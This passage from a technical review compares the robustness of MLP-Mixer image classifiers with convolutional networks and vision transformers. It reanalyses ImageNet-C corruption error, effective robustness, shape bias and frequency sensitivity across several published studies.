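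The labels "convolutional" and "transformer" are too coarse to predict transfer, though. *BlackboxBench* (2023) compared ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin and found high transfer between ConvNeXt and Swin, although one uses convolution and the other attention. Hwang and colleagues also placed ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T in the same cluster.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained networks produce perturbations that transfer better than those from normally trained ones, both within and between convolutional networks and transformers. The same test should be feasible on a Mixer, since Tang and colleagues trained a Mixer-B/16 on a mixture that included adversarial images. This raised its accuracy under the worst of several attacks from 0.1% to 13.5% at their medium budgets, and its ordinary accuracy from 62.6% to 68.3%. If its perturbations also transferred better to transformers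 and ResNets, that would suggest that the low transfer rates from ordinary Mixers are due more to their training than to token mixing.

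## Image corruptions and natural distribution shift

Unlike adversarial perturbations, corruptions such as noise, fog and camera shake are not designed to fool a particular network. Two studies from 2021 tested released Mixers on such images and reached different conclusions about whether Mixers are more robust than convolutional networks. The disagreement matters less than it seems because neither study separates the effect of the architecture from that of the training recipe.

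### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of robustness to image corruptions. The test consists of the ImageNet validation photographs altered by 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, which gives 75 versions of the validation set. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital effects (such as pixelation and JPEG compression). Researchers may train a network on other distortions, but not on these 15.

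To score a network f on a corruption c, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates E over the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, and lower is better. If AlexNet's error rates on one corruption add up to 400% and another network's add up to 300%, that network's corruption error is 75%. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. Because of this division, an mCE of 75% does not mean that the network misclassifies 75% of the pictures.

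Some studies report a plain average of the error rates instead. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) gives both figures and notes that papers differ slightly in how they prepare the ImageNet-C images. Some researchers also include four extra corruptions made by Hendrycks and Dietterich, so a score over 19 corruptions is not comparable with one over 15.

### Results for Mixers, and the problem of accuracy

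Benz and colleagues tested eight of their checkpoints on the 15 corruptions. Both vision transformers were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, and both Mixers were trained on ImageNet alone.

| Checkpoint | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 82.89 | 64.11 | 45.46 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.43 | 58.85 | 51.98 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 81.18 | 52.03 | 60.49 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 76.47 | 47.00 | 67.35 |
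| ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 39.17 | 76.70 |
| ResNet-18 (SWSL) | 73.29 | 37.84 | 78.30 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 71.77 | 40.47 | 75.84 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.76 | 32.92 | 84.67 |

The mCEs of the two ordinary ResNets agree with the values Hendrycks and Dietterich published (84.7 and 76.7), so Benz and colleagues probably prepared the images in the standard way. Mixer-B/16 is 7.8 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrupted images and almost equally accurate on ordinary ones. The transformers do better still, and their lead is especially large for some corruptions, such as zoom blur and snow.

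Most of the other pairs in the table are harder to interpret because the networks also differ in accuracy on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich had the same problem with convolutional networks. ResNet-50's mCE is far below AlexNet's, but after they subtracted each network's error on clean images, the results suggested that robustness itself had declined from AlexNet to ResNet.

### Effective robustness

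Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate a model's robustness from its accuracy on the ordinary test set. In their example, one model falls from 80% on the ordinary test set to 75% on shifted data, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

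They fit a curve β to many standard models and define the effective robustness of a model f as the gap between its accuracy on shifted data and the curve:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero. Taori and colleagues fit a straight line after converting each accuracy p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a straight line through the raw percentages would eventually predict accuracies above 100% or below 0%.

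"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet models, none of them Mixers, in 213 test conditions. For ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in nearly the same way as the original, a line relating accuracy on the two test sets fitted 78 standard models almost perfectly. Changing the architecture raised accuracy on shifted photographs only about as much as the higher ordinary accuracy predicted. The main exception was training on much larger datasets, but even this gave an effective robustness (accuracy above the line) of only one or two percentage points, and a ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M had none.

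Robustness to synthetic changes, such as those in ImageNet-C, has been found to predict robustness to natural changes only weakly. A good score on blurred and noisy pictures is therefore only weak evidence that a network will do well on photographs from a new source.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general these trends are, using more than 3,000 trained models on several datasets. They used the probit scale, which converts each accuracy to the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The linear fit for ImageNet-V2 over 219 models had an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect line. Changing the hyperparameters, the number of training passes or the size of the training set moved models along the same line.

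They offer a simple model of why this happens. Suppose each of two classes is a round cloud of points, and a linear classifier draws a boundary between them. On the probit scale, the classifier's accuracy is m, the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary divided by the cloud's spread. If the shift multiplies the distance by α and the spread by γ, every classifier's m becomes mα/γ, so all classifiers lie on a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 84% accuracy falls to 76%, and one with 98% falls to 92%. The shift may also move the centres in a random direction, but in high dimensions this has little effect on classifiers that do not depend on that direction.

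The model also predicts that the line should fail when a shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size, as adding independent noise to each pixel does. On CIFAR-10, such noise gave an R² of only 0.44, while noise with the same correlations between pixels as the images gave 0.93. Every corruption followed a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on the CIFAR-10 version, which is some reason to use effective robustness here. But researchers have to check the fit for each dataset. For tissue images from a new hospital, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from 50% to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that with noisy data and many irrelevant features, the relationship can even reverse, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data.

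### A worked example

Benz and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness, but their table allows a rough estimate. The line through ResNet-18 (69.76, 32.92) and ResNet-50 (76.13, 39.17) has a slope of 6.25/6.37 = 0.98. For Mixer-B/16, with an accuracy of 76.47%, it predicts

$$39.17 + 0.98 \times (76.47 - 76.13) \approx 39.5$$

Mixer-B/16 actually scores 47.0%, so its effective robustness is about +7.5 points. The table gives the same calculation for the other checkpoints, using one linear fit to the percentages and another to the log-odds.

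| Checkpoint | Effective robustness, percentages | Effective robustness, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16 | +7.5 | +7.5 |
| Mixer-L/16 | +5.6 | +5.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | +14.5 | +13.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | +18.3 | +16.3 |
| ResNet-18 (SWSL) | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | +7.9 | +6.7 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because a line through two points always fits exactly and so doesn't show how far an ordinary convolutional network might fall from it. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, VGG-19, an older convolutional network, has higher ordinary accuracy than ResNet-18 (72.4% against 69.8%) but a worse mCE (88.9 against 84.7). Its mCE is about 7.5 points above a line through the two ResNets, while Mixer-B/16's is about 9 points below its corresponding line. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-19 reduces its gap to about 2.5 points, so details other than the way a network mixes positions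 can matter a great deal.

The slope of the line hardly affects the estimate for Mixer-B/16, because the model's ordinary accuracy is almost the same as ResNet-50's. The estimates for the transformers and the SWSL ResNet-50 are less reliable, because the line has to extend five to seven points beyond ResNet-50 and the choice of scale alone changes them by one or two points.

Token mixing may not be the cause of the 7.5-point gap, even if the gap is reliable. The SWSL ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the ordinary ResNet-50 but about the same effective robustness as Mixer-B/16, so extra training data can produce a gap of this size. Mixer-B/16 had no extra data, but the RandAugment and mixup used to train it could have a similar effect. RandAugment changes the brightness and contrast of training images, and both changes are among the 15 corruptions.

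### A study that finds no advantage

Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021) compared 20 pretrained models in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*. They report instead that Mixers perform similarly to convolutional networks on ImageNet-C and that vision transformers do significantly better than both. The base-size Mixer and ResNet-50 have the same reported mCE, 65.54%.

Their mCE is not the standard one. They used only severities 2 and 5 and did not divide by AlexNet's errors. The text describes the corruption error as the sum of the error rates at these two severities, but the printed formula subtracts one from the other:

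$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = E_{2,c}^f - E_{5,c}^f$$

This would normally be negative, because a network makes more mistakes at severity 5. The published values can't be sums either. If AlexNet's mCE of 83.18% were a sum, its average error on corrupted images would be 41.6%, lower than its 43.6% error on clean ones. The values are almost certainly averages of the two error rates. The 65.54% for Mixer-B therefore resembles Benz and colleagues' 67.35% only by chance, because the first is an error rate and the second is a ratio to AlexNet's error.

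The closest quantity in Benz and colleagues' results is the average error over all five severities, which is 100% minus the ImageNet-C accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, Benz (%) | Accuracy, Morrison (%) | Corrupted error, Benz (%) | Corrupted error, Morrison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 60.8 | 65.5 |
| Mixer, base | 76.5 | 72.5 | 53.0 | 65.5 |
| Mixer, large | 71.8 | 68.3 | 59.5 | 69.7 |
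| ViT, base | 81.4 | 75.7 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| ViT, large | 82.9 | 79.2 | 35.9 | 49.0 |

Using severities 2 and 5 should raise every model's error, since they are harder on average than the full range. It raises ResNet-50's error by 4.7 points, but the Mixers' and transformers' errors are 10 to 17 points higher. The choice of severities also can't explain why the Mixers and transformers score 3.5 to 5.7 points lower on clean images than in Benz and colleagues' study, while ResNet-50 scores the same.

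Identical values to two decimal places suggest a copying error, but the Mixer's result is plausible without one. Its error rises by 12.5 points from one study to the other, which is within the range of increases for the other three patch-based models. With 20 models spread over about 50 points, the chance that some pair would match to two decimals by coincidence is roughly 4%.

More likely, something in the evaluation lowered the accuracy of the Mixers and the ViTs. All four of these models use weights that Google trained and the timm library distributes. Morrison and colleagues got the expected accuracy (81.8%) for DeiT-B, which is also a patch-based transformer but comes from Facebook, so using patches is not the problem. Preprocessing that suits ResNet-50 and DeiT but not Google's models, such as normalising pixel values in the same way for every model, would produce this pattern. Shao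 and colleagues found the same pattern in the clean accuracies they measured before their attacks, which were low for Mixer-B/16 and ViT-B/16 and normal for DeiT-B/16, although they used only 1,000 images.

Morrison and colleagues don't describe their preprocessing in the paper, so the cause is unknown. They released their code, and a quick test would be to run the base-size Mixer on clean validation images with the preprocessing its weights expect. An accuracy of about 76.5% would mean that their Mixer figures are too low.

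Their figures are also more favourable to Mixers than their conclusion is. The large Mixer has a lower clean accuracy than VGG-16 (68.3% against 69.6%), but its corrupted error is 5.5 points lower. The base-size Mixer is 0.8 points more accurate than GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, and its corrupted error is 3.3 points lower. In both studies, then, the Mixers do somewhat better on corrupted images than convolutional networks of similar clean accuracy. The studies differ mainly on the size of this advantage and on the Mixers' clean accuracy.

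### Mixers and ResNets with the same recipe

Chen and colleagues trained their ResNets, transformers and Mixers with basic preprocessing and the SAM optimiser, so the models share most of their training recipe. They tested them on ImageNet-V2, on ImageNet-C with 19 corruptions, and on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The six ResNets trained with SAM have accuracies from 76.7% to 81.1%, which is enough to fit a line and roughly estimate the scatter. In the table, the number in brackets is the distance in points from a least-squares line through these six.

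| Model, trained with SAM | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 64.6 | 23.3 | 46.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.3 | 67.3 | 25.7 | 52.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.9 | 67.5 (−0.6) | 26.4 (−0.3) | 56.5 (+3.9) |
| Mixer-B/16 | 77.4 | 63.9 (−1.4) | 24.7 (+0.6) | 48.8 (+0.7) |
| Mixer-B/8 | 79.0 | 65.5 (−1.6) | 23.5 (−2.3) | 48.9 (−2.1) |

Mixer-B/16 lies only 0.7 points from the ResNet line for corruptions, which is negligible because the ResNets themselves deviate from it by up to 1.3 points. The 7.5-point advantage in Benz and colleagues' results has almost disappeared, as one would expect if it came from RandAugment and mixup. This evidence is indirect because the two comparisons use different corruptions and different ResNets. Chen and colleagues also trained Mixer-B/16 with RandAugment and mixup and got the same ordinary accuracy as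 Benz and colleagues' checkpoint (76.5%), but they report corruption scores only for models without these augmentations. Running ImageNet-C on that Mixer and on the ResNet-152 they trained with the same augmentations would test this explanation directly.

Under this recipe, the transformer is still about four points better on corruptions, which suggests that attention adds robustness that a Mixer's token mixing does not. The advantage does not extend to ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet-R, consistent with Taori and colleagues' finding that synthetic robustness transfers poorly to natural shifts. On ImageNet-V2, the Mixers are slightly worse than ResNets of equal accuracy. This gap is small but probably real, because the six ResNets lie within about 0.2 points of their fitted line.

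Tang and colleagues, who also trained their networks with shared settings, rank convolutional networks first on corruptions and natural shifts, transformers second and Mixers last. This reverses the order in Benz and colleagues' table, but the ranking uses raw scores, which are not adjusted for accuracy on ordinary images. The five best networks on ImageNet-C are all convolutional, and three of them (ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101 and ResNet-152) are also among the five most accurate on ordinary images. Mixer-B/16 reached only 62.6% on ordinary images under their recipe, so a low score on corrupted images is to be expected. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how well the recipe suited convolutional networks.

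ImageNet-A, which Tang and colleagues also used, is especially hard to interpret for a weak model. Its developers collected photographs from the web and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while scores rise steeply for models above that level. A single straight line would therefore not describe the trend, and a Mixer at 62.6% falls in the range where scores barely differ between models.

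Other MLP-based networks raise the same problem with training recipes. In *ResMLP*, Touvron, Bojanowski and Caron (2021) trained their networks with heavy augmentation and, in some versions, distillation, in which the network also learns from another network's predictions. *Pay Attention to MLPs* (2021) reports 79.6% ImageNet accuracy without extra data for gMLP-S, a gated design with 20 million weights. This is within the accuracy range of Chen and colleagues' ResNets, so placing gMLP-S on the line would not require the long extrapolation needed for a poorly trained Mixer. The comparison would still be fair only if the ResNets were trained with the same augmentation.

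### Patch size

Chen and colleagues' results also show that smaller patches improve a Mixer's accuracy more on clean images than on corrupted ones. The table gives the gain in percentage points from halving the patch width of models trained with SAM.

| Change | Gain on ImageNet | Gain on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Mixer-S/16 to Mixer-S/8 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Mixer-B/32 to Mixer-B/16 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Mixer-B/16 to Mixer-B/8 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
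| ViT-S/16 to ViT-S/8 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 | 6.3 | 5.8 |

Transformers gain nearly as much from smaller patches on corrupted images as on clean ones, while Mixers gain at most about half as much. One possible reason is that a token from a larger patch combines more pixel values (3,072 for a patch 32 pixels wide, 192 for one 8 pixels wide), so random noise has more chance to cancel. A transformer could compensate for noisier small tokens by averaging over similar patches, but a Mixer's token-mixing weights can't select patches by their content. Testing this would require separate scores for each corruption, because the explanation applies to noise and much less to fog or blur.

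Effective robustness is positive for some Mixers and negative for others. On ImageNet-C, Mixer-B/16 is slightly above the ResNet line and Mixer-B/8 is two points below it.

### What sharpness-aware and adversarial training change

SAM improved Mixer-B/16 on every test without any change to its architecture. Accuracy rose by 11 points on ImageNet, from 50.8% to 63.9% on ImageNet-V2, from 14.5% to 24.7% on ImageNet-R and from 33.8% to 48.8% on ImageNet-C. SAM raised ResNet-152's accuracy on ImageNet-C by only 2.2 points. Taori and colleagues call a gain in accuracy on shifted data relative robustness, as distinct from effective robustness.

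Chen and colleagues conclude that SAM improves robustness even more than clean accuracy, because it raised the Mixer's accuracy on corrupted images by a relative 44.4% and its clean accuracy by 16.6%. But the same absolute gain is a larger percentage of a lower starting value. In log-odds, the two gains are nearly equal, at 0.62 for corrupted images and 0.55 for clean ones, so most of the gain in robustness is what we would expect from a better classifier.

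Mixer-B/16 adversarially trained with single-step perturbations of at most 2/255 reached 42.5% accuracy under ten steps of PGD at the same budget. Adding SAM to the training raised this to 59.8%, close to ResNet-152 (61.0%) and ViT-B/16 (62.0%) trained the same way, so a Mixer's tendency to overfit does not rule out adversarial training.

On the other tests, adversarial training raised the Mixer's ImageNet-R accuracy from 24.7% to 29.0% compared with SAM alone, but lowered its ImageNet-C accuracy from 48.8% to 45.9% and its ImageNet-V2 accuracy from 63.9% to 60.2%. Tang and colleagues, however, report that adversarial training makes transformers and Mixers more robust to every kind of noise they tested. It also made their Mixer-B/16 more accurate on ordinary images but made Chen and colleagues' less accurate, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues trained on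 a mix of clean and adversarial images, which may have worked mainly as additional augmentation for a Mixer with a weak baseline.

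## Reliance on texture, shape and spatial frequency

Noise, frost and JPEG compression damage texture more than the outlines of objects, so a network that recognises objects by texture should lose more accuracy on corrupted images than one that recognises them by shape. In the usual test of this preference, released Mixers favour shape more than ResNet-50 does and less than the largest vision transformers do. But changing the training recipe of a ResNet-50 can shift its score by more than any of these differences, and a high shape score is a poor predictor of robustness.

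### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested what happens when an image's shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, in 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and clock. They kept only photographs that four convolutional networks all classified correctly. They combined the two sets by style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. Five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category gave 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280 images. They left the 80 images with matching shape and texture categories out of the analysis.

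The shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and picked one of the 16 categories. Their shape bias was 95.9%. Other participants still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shapes and pick the texture. The four convolutional networks had shape biases of 17.2% (VGG-16), 22.1% (ResNet-50), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet).

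Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either the shape or the texture cue, so it ignores all other answers. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), a ResNet-50 gave the shape answer for 11.7% of the images and the texture answer for 48.4%. Its shape bias is 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%, which leaves out the other 40% of the images. Shape bias can therefore rise without the network recognising more shapes. Hermann and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 that had learned its features by predicting how far an image had been rotated. Its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for ordinary training, mainly because it gave fewer texture answers (29.8% against 48.2%). It gave only slightly more shape answers (14.2% against 13.5%).

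### Shape bias of released Mixers

Morrison and colleagues ran the test on the same 20 pretrained models they had tested on corrupted images. The table leaves out three distilled versions of DeiT, which scored between 31.1% and 39.6%.

| Family | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|
| Convolutional | VGG-16 16.1, ResNet-50 26.2, GoogLeNet 28.5, AlexNet 29.8 |
| MLP-Mixer | base 36.9, large 38.6 |
| ViT | base 49.1, large 55.4 |
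| DeiT | tiny 29.4, small 38.3, base 42.3 |
| CaiT | XXS24 34.2, S24 38.7 |
| Swin | tiny 25.2, small 27.4, base 36.4, large 40.2 |

Both Mixers have a higher shape bias than all four convolutional networks, and the base-size Mixer leads ResNet-50 by 10.7 points. The Mixers' average (37.8%) is close to that of the 14 transformers (37.4%). But the transformers range over 30 points, nearly three times the gap between the Mixer and ResNet-50, and the smallest Swin scores below ResNet-50. The type of token mixing is therefore a poor predictor of a model's shape bias.

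Morrison and colleagues saw no relationship between shape bias and the number of weights. That is true across the whole set of models, where VGG-16 has 138 million weights and the lowest shape bias. Within each transformer family, however, the larger model always scores higher, including among the distilled DeiTs. The large Mixer also scores slightly higher than the base one, although it is a worse classifier.

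Two measurement problems make the exact values uncertain. With PyTorch's pretrained weights, Hermann and colleagues got 26.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 10% for VGG-16. Morrison and colleagues' figures are 2.9, 4.1 and 6.1 points higher, with the largest difference for the lowest score. They probably counted the 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same class. A correct answer on such an image is both a shape answer and a texture answer, which pulls every score towards 50%, and 80 such images would produce a shift of about the observed size. Correcting for this would put the base-size Mixer at about 35% and ResNet-50 at 22%, slightly widening the gap. The second problem is that the Mixers and ViTs in this study had unusually low accuracy on clean images, probably because of the preprocessing. This could also have changed their shape bias, in a direction that is hard to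 predict.

### How much of the difference comes from training

Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with more and more augmentation. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops and flips | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 |
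| + crops that cover at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| + stronger augmentation | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| + three times as many training passes | 62.2 | 71.1 |

In the fourth row, an ordinary convolutional network matches the shape bias of the base-size Mixer, and its accuracy is about the 76.4% that Tolstikhin and colleagues report for that Mixer. Colour distortion alone added 6.3 points to ResNet-50's shape bias, so the RandAugment in the Mixer's recipe could explain much of its 10.7-point lead. Measuring the shape bias of the Mixer-B/16 that Chen and colleagues trained with only basic preprocessing would show how much of the lead comes from augmentation.

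Standard random cropping helps a network tolerate shifts but also pushes it towards texture, because it often cuts off most of an object's outline and leaves the texture intact. Training ResNet-50 with centre crops instead raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

Architecture had a smaller effect when Hermann and colleagues held the training constant. They used the same settings to train a ResNet-50 and a version with local self-attention in place of every convolution. The attention model scored 20.2% and the convolutional one 23.2%. Morrison and colleagues' results also suggest that training may matter, because ViT-B and DeiT-B are the same network trained differently, and their scores differ by 6.8 points.

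Architecture limits which cues a network can use. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 in which each feature depends on only a small square of the image. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, about the size of a Mixer's patch, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 80.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50. When they trained and tested the networks on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces each image's texture with the style of a random painting, the figures were 29.3% and 79.0%. Local detail is therefore enough for a good score on ImageNet, but using shape requires combining distant parts of the image. A Mixer can do this from its first layer because its token mixing covers the whole image. However, ordinary ImageNet training does little to encourage this, since texture works so well.

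Training on Stylized ImageNet removes that option. It raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% with no change to the architecture.

### What the test leaves out

A network with a low shape bias can still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze two trained networks and fitted linear classifiers to their internal features on the cue-conflict images. Using features from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the shape category for 77.9% of images and the texture category for 65.6%. Using features from ResNet-50 just before its final averaging step, they identified shape for 66.2% and texture for 80.9%. Shape was harder to read out after the averaging. Mixers also average over positions at the end, so they might lose shape information there too, unless token mixing has already spread it across the tokens.

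The test images are also a problem. Style transfer relies on the features of an ImageNet-trained convolutional network, so the images are not independent of the kind of model under test. Participants asked to name the texture were right for only 14.2% of images, where guessing would give 6.25%. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes of objects with textures instead of using style transfer, and the convolutional networks' texture bias was weaker. The version of a network also matters, as AlexNet scored 42.9% in one software library and 25.3% in another, a difference larger than the gap between the base-size Mixer and ResNet-50.

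Newer tests do not force a network to choose between two cues. Burgert and colleagues (2025) suppress cues one at a time and measure how much a network depends on each. Doshi and colleagues (2025) use visual anagrams, in which the same pieces form different objects depending on their arrangement. An anagram test would be particularly informative for a Mixer, because only token mixing can distinguish two arrangements of the same patches. It would show how much token mixing, which uses roughly 3% of the weights, contributes to recognising shape.

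Patch shuffling, another common measure of shape reliance, would be misleading for a Mixer. Researchers shuffle the patches of test images, which destroys shape but keeps local texture, and treat a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the network uses shape. A Mixer's token-mixing weights are tied to fixed positions, so shuffling would disrupt token mixing even if those weights carried no information about shape.

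### Low and high spatial frequencies

Filtering can also show which parts of an image a network uses. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones (low frequencies) to fine ones (high frequencies). For example, a row of eight pixels might have the values 10, 12, 10, 12, 50, 52, 50, 52. Averaging each pair gives 11, 11, 11, 11, 51, 51, 51, 51, which keeps the step in the middle and loses the fine stripes. Subtracting these averages from the original values gives −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, which keeps the stripes and loses the step. A low-pass filter keeps roughly the averages, and a high-pass filter keeps roughly the differences.

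Benz and colleagues applied low-pass and high-pass filters to the 2017 competition images and measured accuracy as they removed more of the spectrum. Under low-pass filtering, the convolutional networks' accuracy fell most sharply. The Mixers' accuracy fell more sharply than the vision transformers' at bandwidths (the width of the remaining frequency range) from 60 to 180. Under high-pass filtering, the transformers' accuracy fell most steeply. Benz and colleagues conclude that Mixers follow the trend of the convolutional networks rather than that of the transformers, regardless of absolute accuracy.

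One sentence of their analysis describes convolutional networks as "more biased towards low-frequency features", which must be a slip. Their introduction and conclusion both associate these networks with high frequencies, and the results of the low-pass test support that association.

Benz and colleagues report these results only as curves and do not quantify the differences. The models also differ in accuracy on unfiltered images, with ResNet-50 (SWSL) classifying 96.3% correctly and ViT-L/16 89.3%. The ResNet therefore has more accuracy to lose, although it does fall below the transformer at small bandwidths. If the transformers were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, as their labels suggest, the extra data could also have made them less dependent on fine detail.

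The difference between Mixers and transformers may come more from what their patch embeddings learned, and therefore from training, than from token mixing. Token mixing could contribute because an attention head can only average over tokens, which smooths out their differences. A Mixer's weights can be negative, like those of a convolutional filter, so a hidden unit can respond to the difference between neighbouring patches. But both architectures mix tokens on a grid only 14 patches wide, and a bandwidth of 60 should still leave patterns of up to about 30 cycles across the picture, or two per patch. The detail that separates the two architectures in this test lies inside single patches, where token mixing cannot act directly.

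Mixers thus resemble transformers in shape bias and convolutional networks in their response to filtering. These findings are compatible because texture and high frequency are not the same thing. A sharp outline contains high frequencies, and a coarse texture such as a zebra's stripes contains low ones. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized ImageNet that had a strong shape bias. It was more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50 to almost every distortion, but less robust to low-pass filtering. They suggest that it relied on sharp edges.

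### Does shape bias make a network robust?

Morrison and colleagues observed that models with more shape bias tend to have lower corruption error, and they present this as agreeing with Geirhos and colleagues. They give no correlation coefficient, but their published values yield one of −0.45 across the 20 models. Ordinary accuracy predicts corruption error far better, with a correlation of −0.95, though shape bias still has some predictive value after controlling for accuracy (a partial correlation of −0.46). The 20 models include six DeiTs and four Swins, so they are not 20 independent observations. The base-size Mixer and ResNet-50 are a clear exception to the trend, since they have the same corruption error in this study although their shape bias differs by 10.7 points.

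A correlation across models can't show that shape bias causes robustness, because some types of training could increase both. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* by changing the training images. They trained a ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes, first on altered images and then on a mixture of altered and ordinary ones. Some of the altered images were edge maps, black-and-white line drawings that a network extracts from photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary images. The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images, the resulting shape bias, and the average accuracy on the 15 corruptions.

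| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Photographs in the style of paintings | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Edge maps in the style of paintings | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

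Training on edge maps made the network answer by shape four times as often as ordinary training did, but lowered its accuracy on corrupted images by 2.7 points. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation helps because it is a strong form of augmentation, and that the greater shape bias is mostly a by-product.

Mummadi and colleagues' ranking of the networks depends on how they measure shape bias. They describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs because it gives more shape answers (46 against 34). The usual measure, shape answers as a share of shape and texture answers combined, reverses the order (75% against 94%) because the stylised network gives almost no texture answers. Across the six networks, accuracy on corrupted images is uncorrelated with the number of shape answers (−0.04)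 and moderately correlated with the share (0.41), but six networks are too few to distinguish 0.41 from zero. Training on edge maps raised both measures without improving robustness, so the main result holds with either. They found the same pattern with 200 classes and with other convolutional networks, but did not test transformers or Mixers.

They also found that a network trained on ordinary images already contains more robust features than its predictions suggest. They froze its convolutional filters and retrained only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers. Retraining on stylised images raised the number of shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images from 63 to 130, and retraining on blurred images raised accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%. The same experiment would be possible on a Mixer, which has the same kind of parameters in its LayerNorms.

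Adversarial training is a second case in which higher shape bias does not bring greater robustness. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested five ResNet-50s with different degrees of adversarial training. Shape bias rose with each increase in training strength. But stronger training also made the networks more susceptible to random image degradations, and rotating the images by 90 degrees halved their accuracy. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that adversarial training lowered a Mixer's accuracy on ImageNet-C.

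### Error consistency

Shape bias reduces a network's behaviour to one number, and two networks with the same number can still fail on different images. Error consistency measures whether two classifiers get the same images wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

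With c_obs for the share actually observed, error consistency is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

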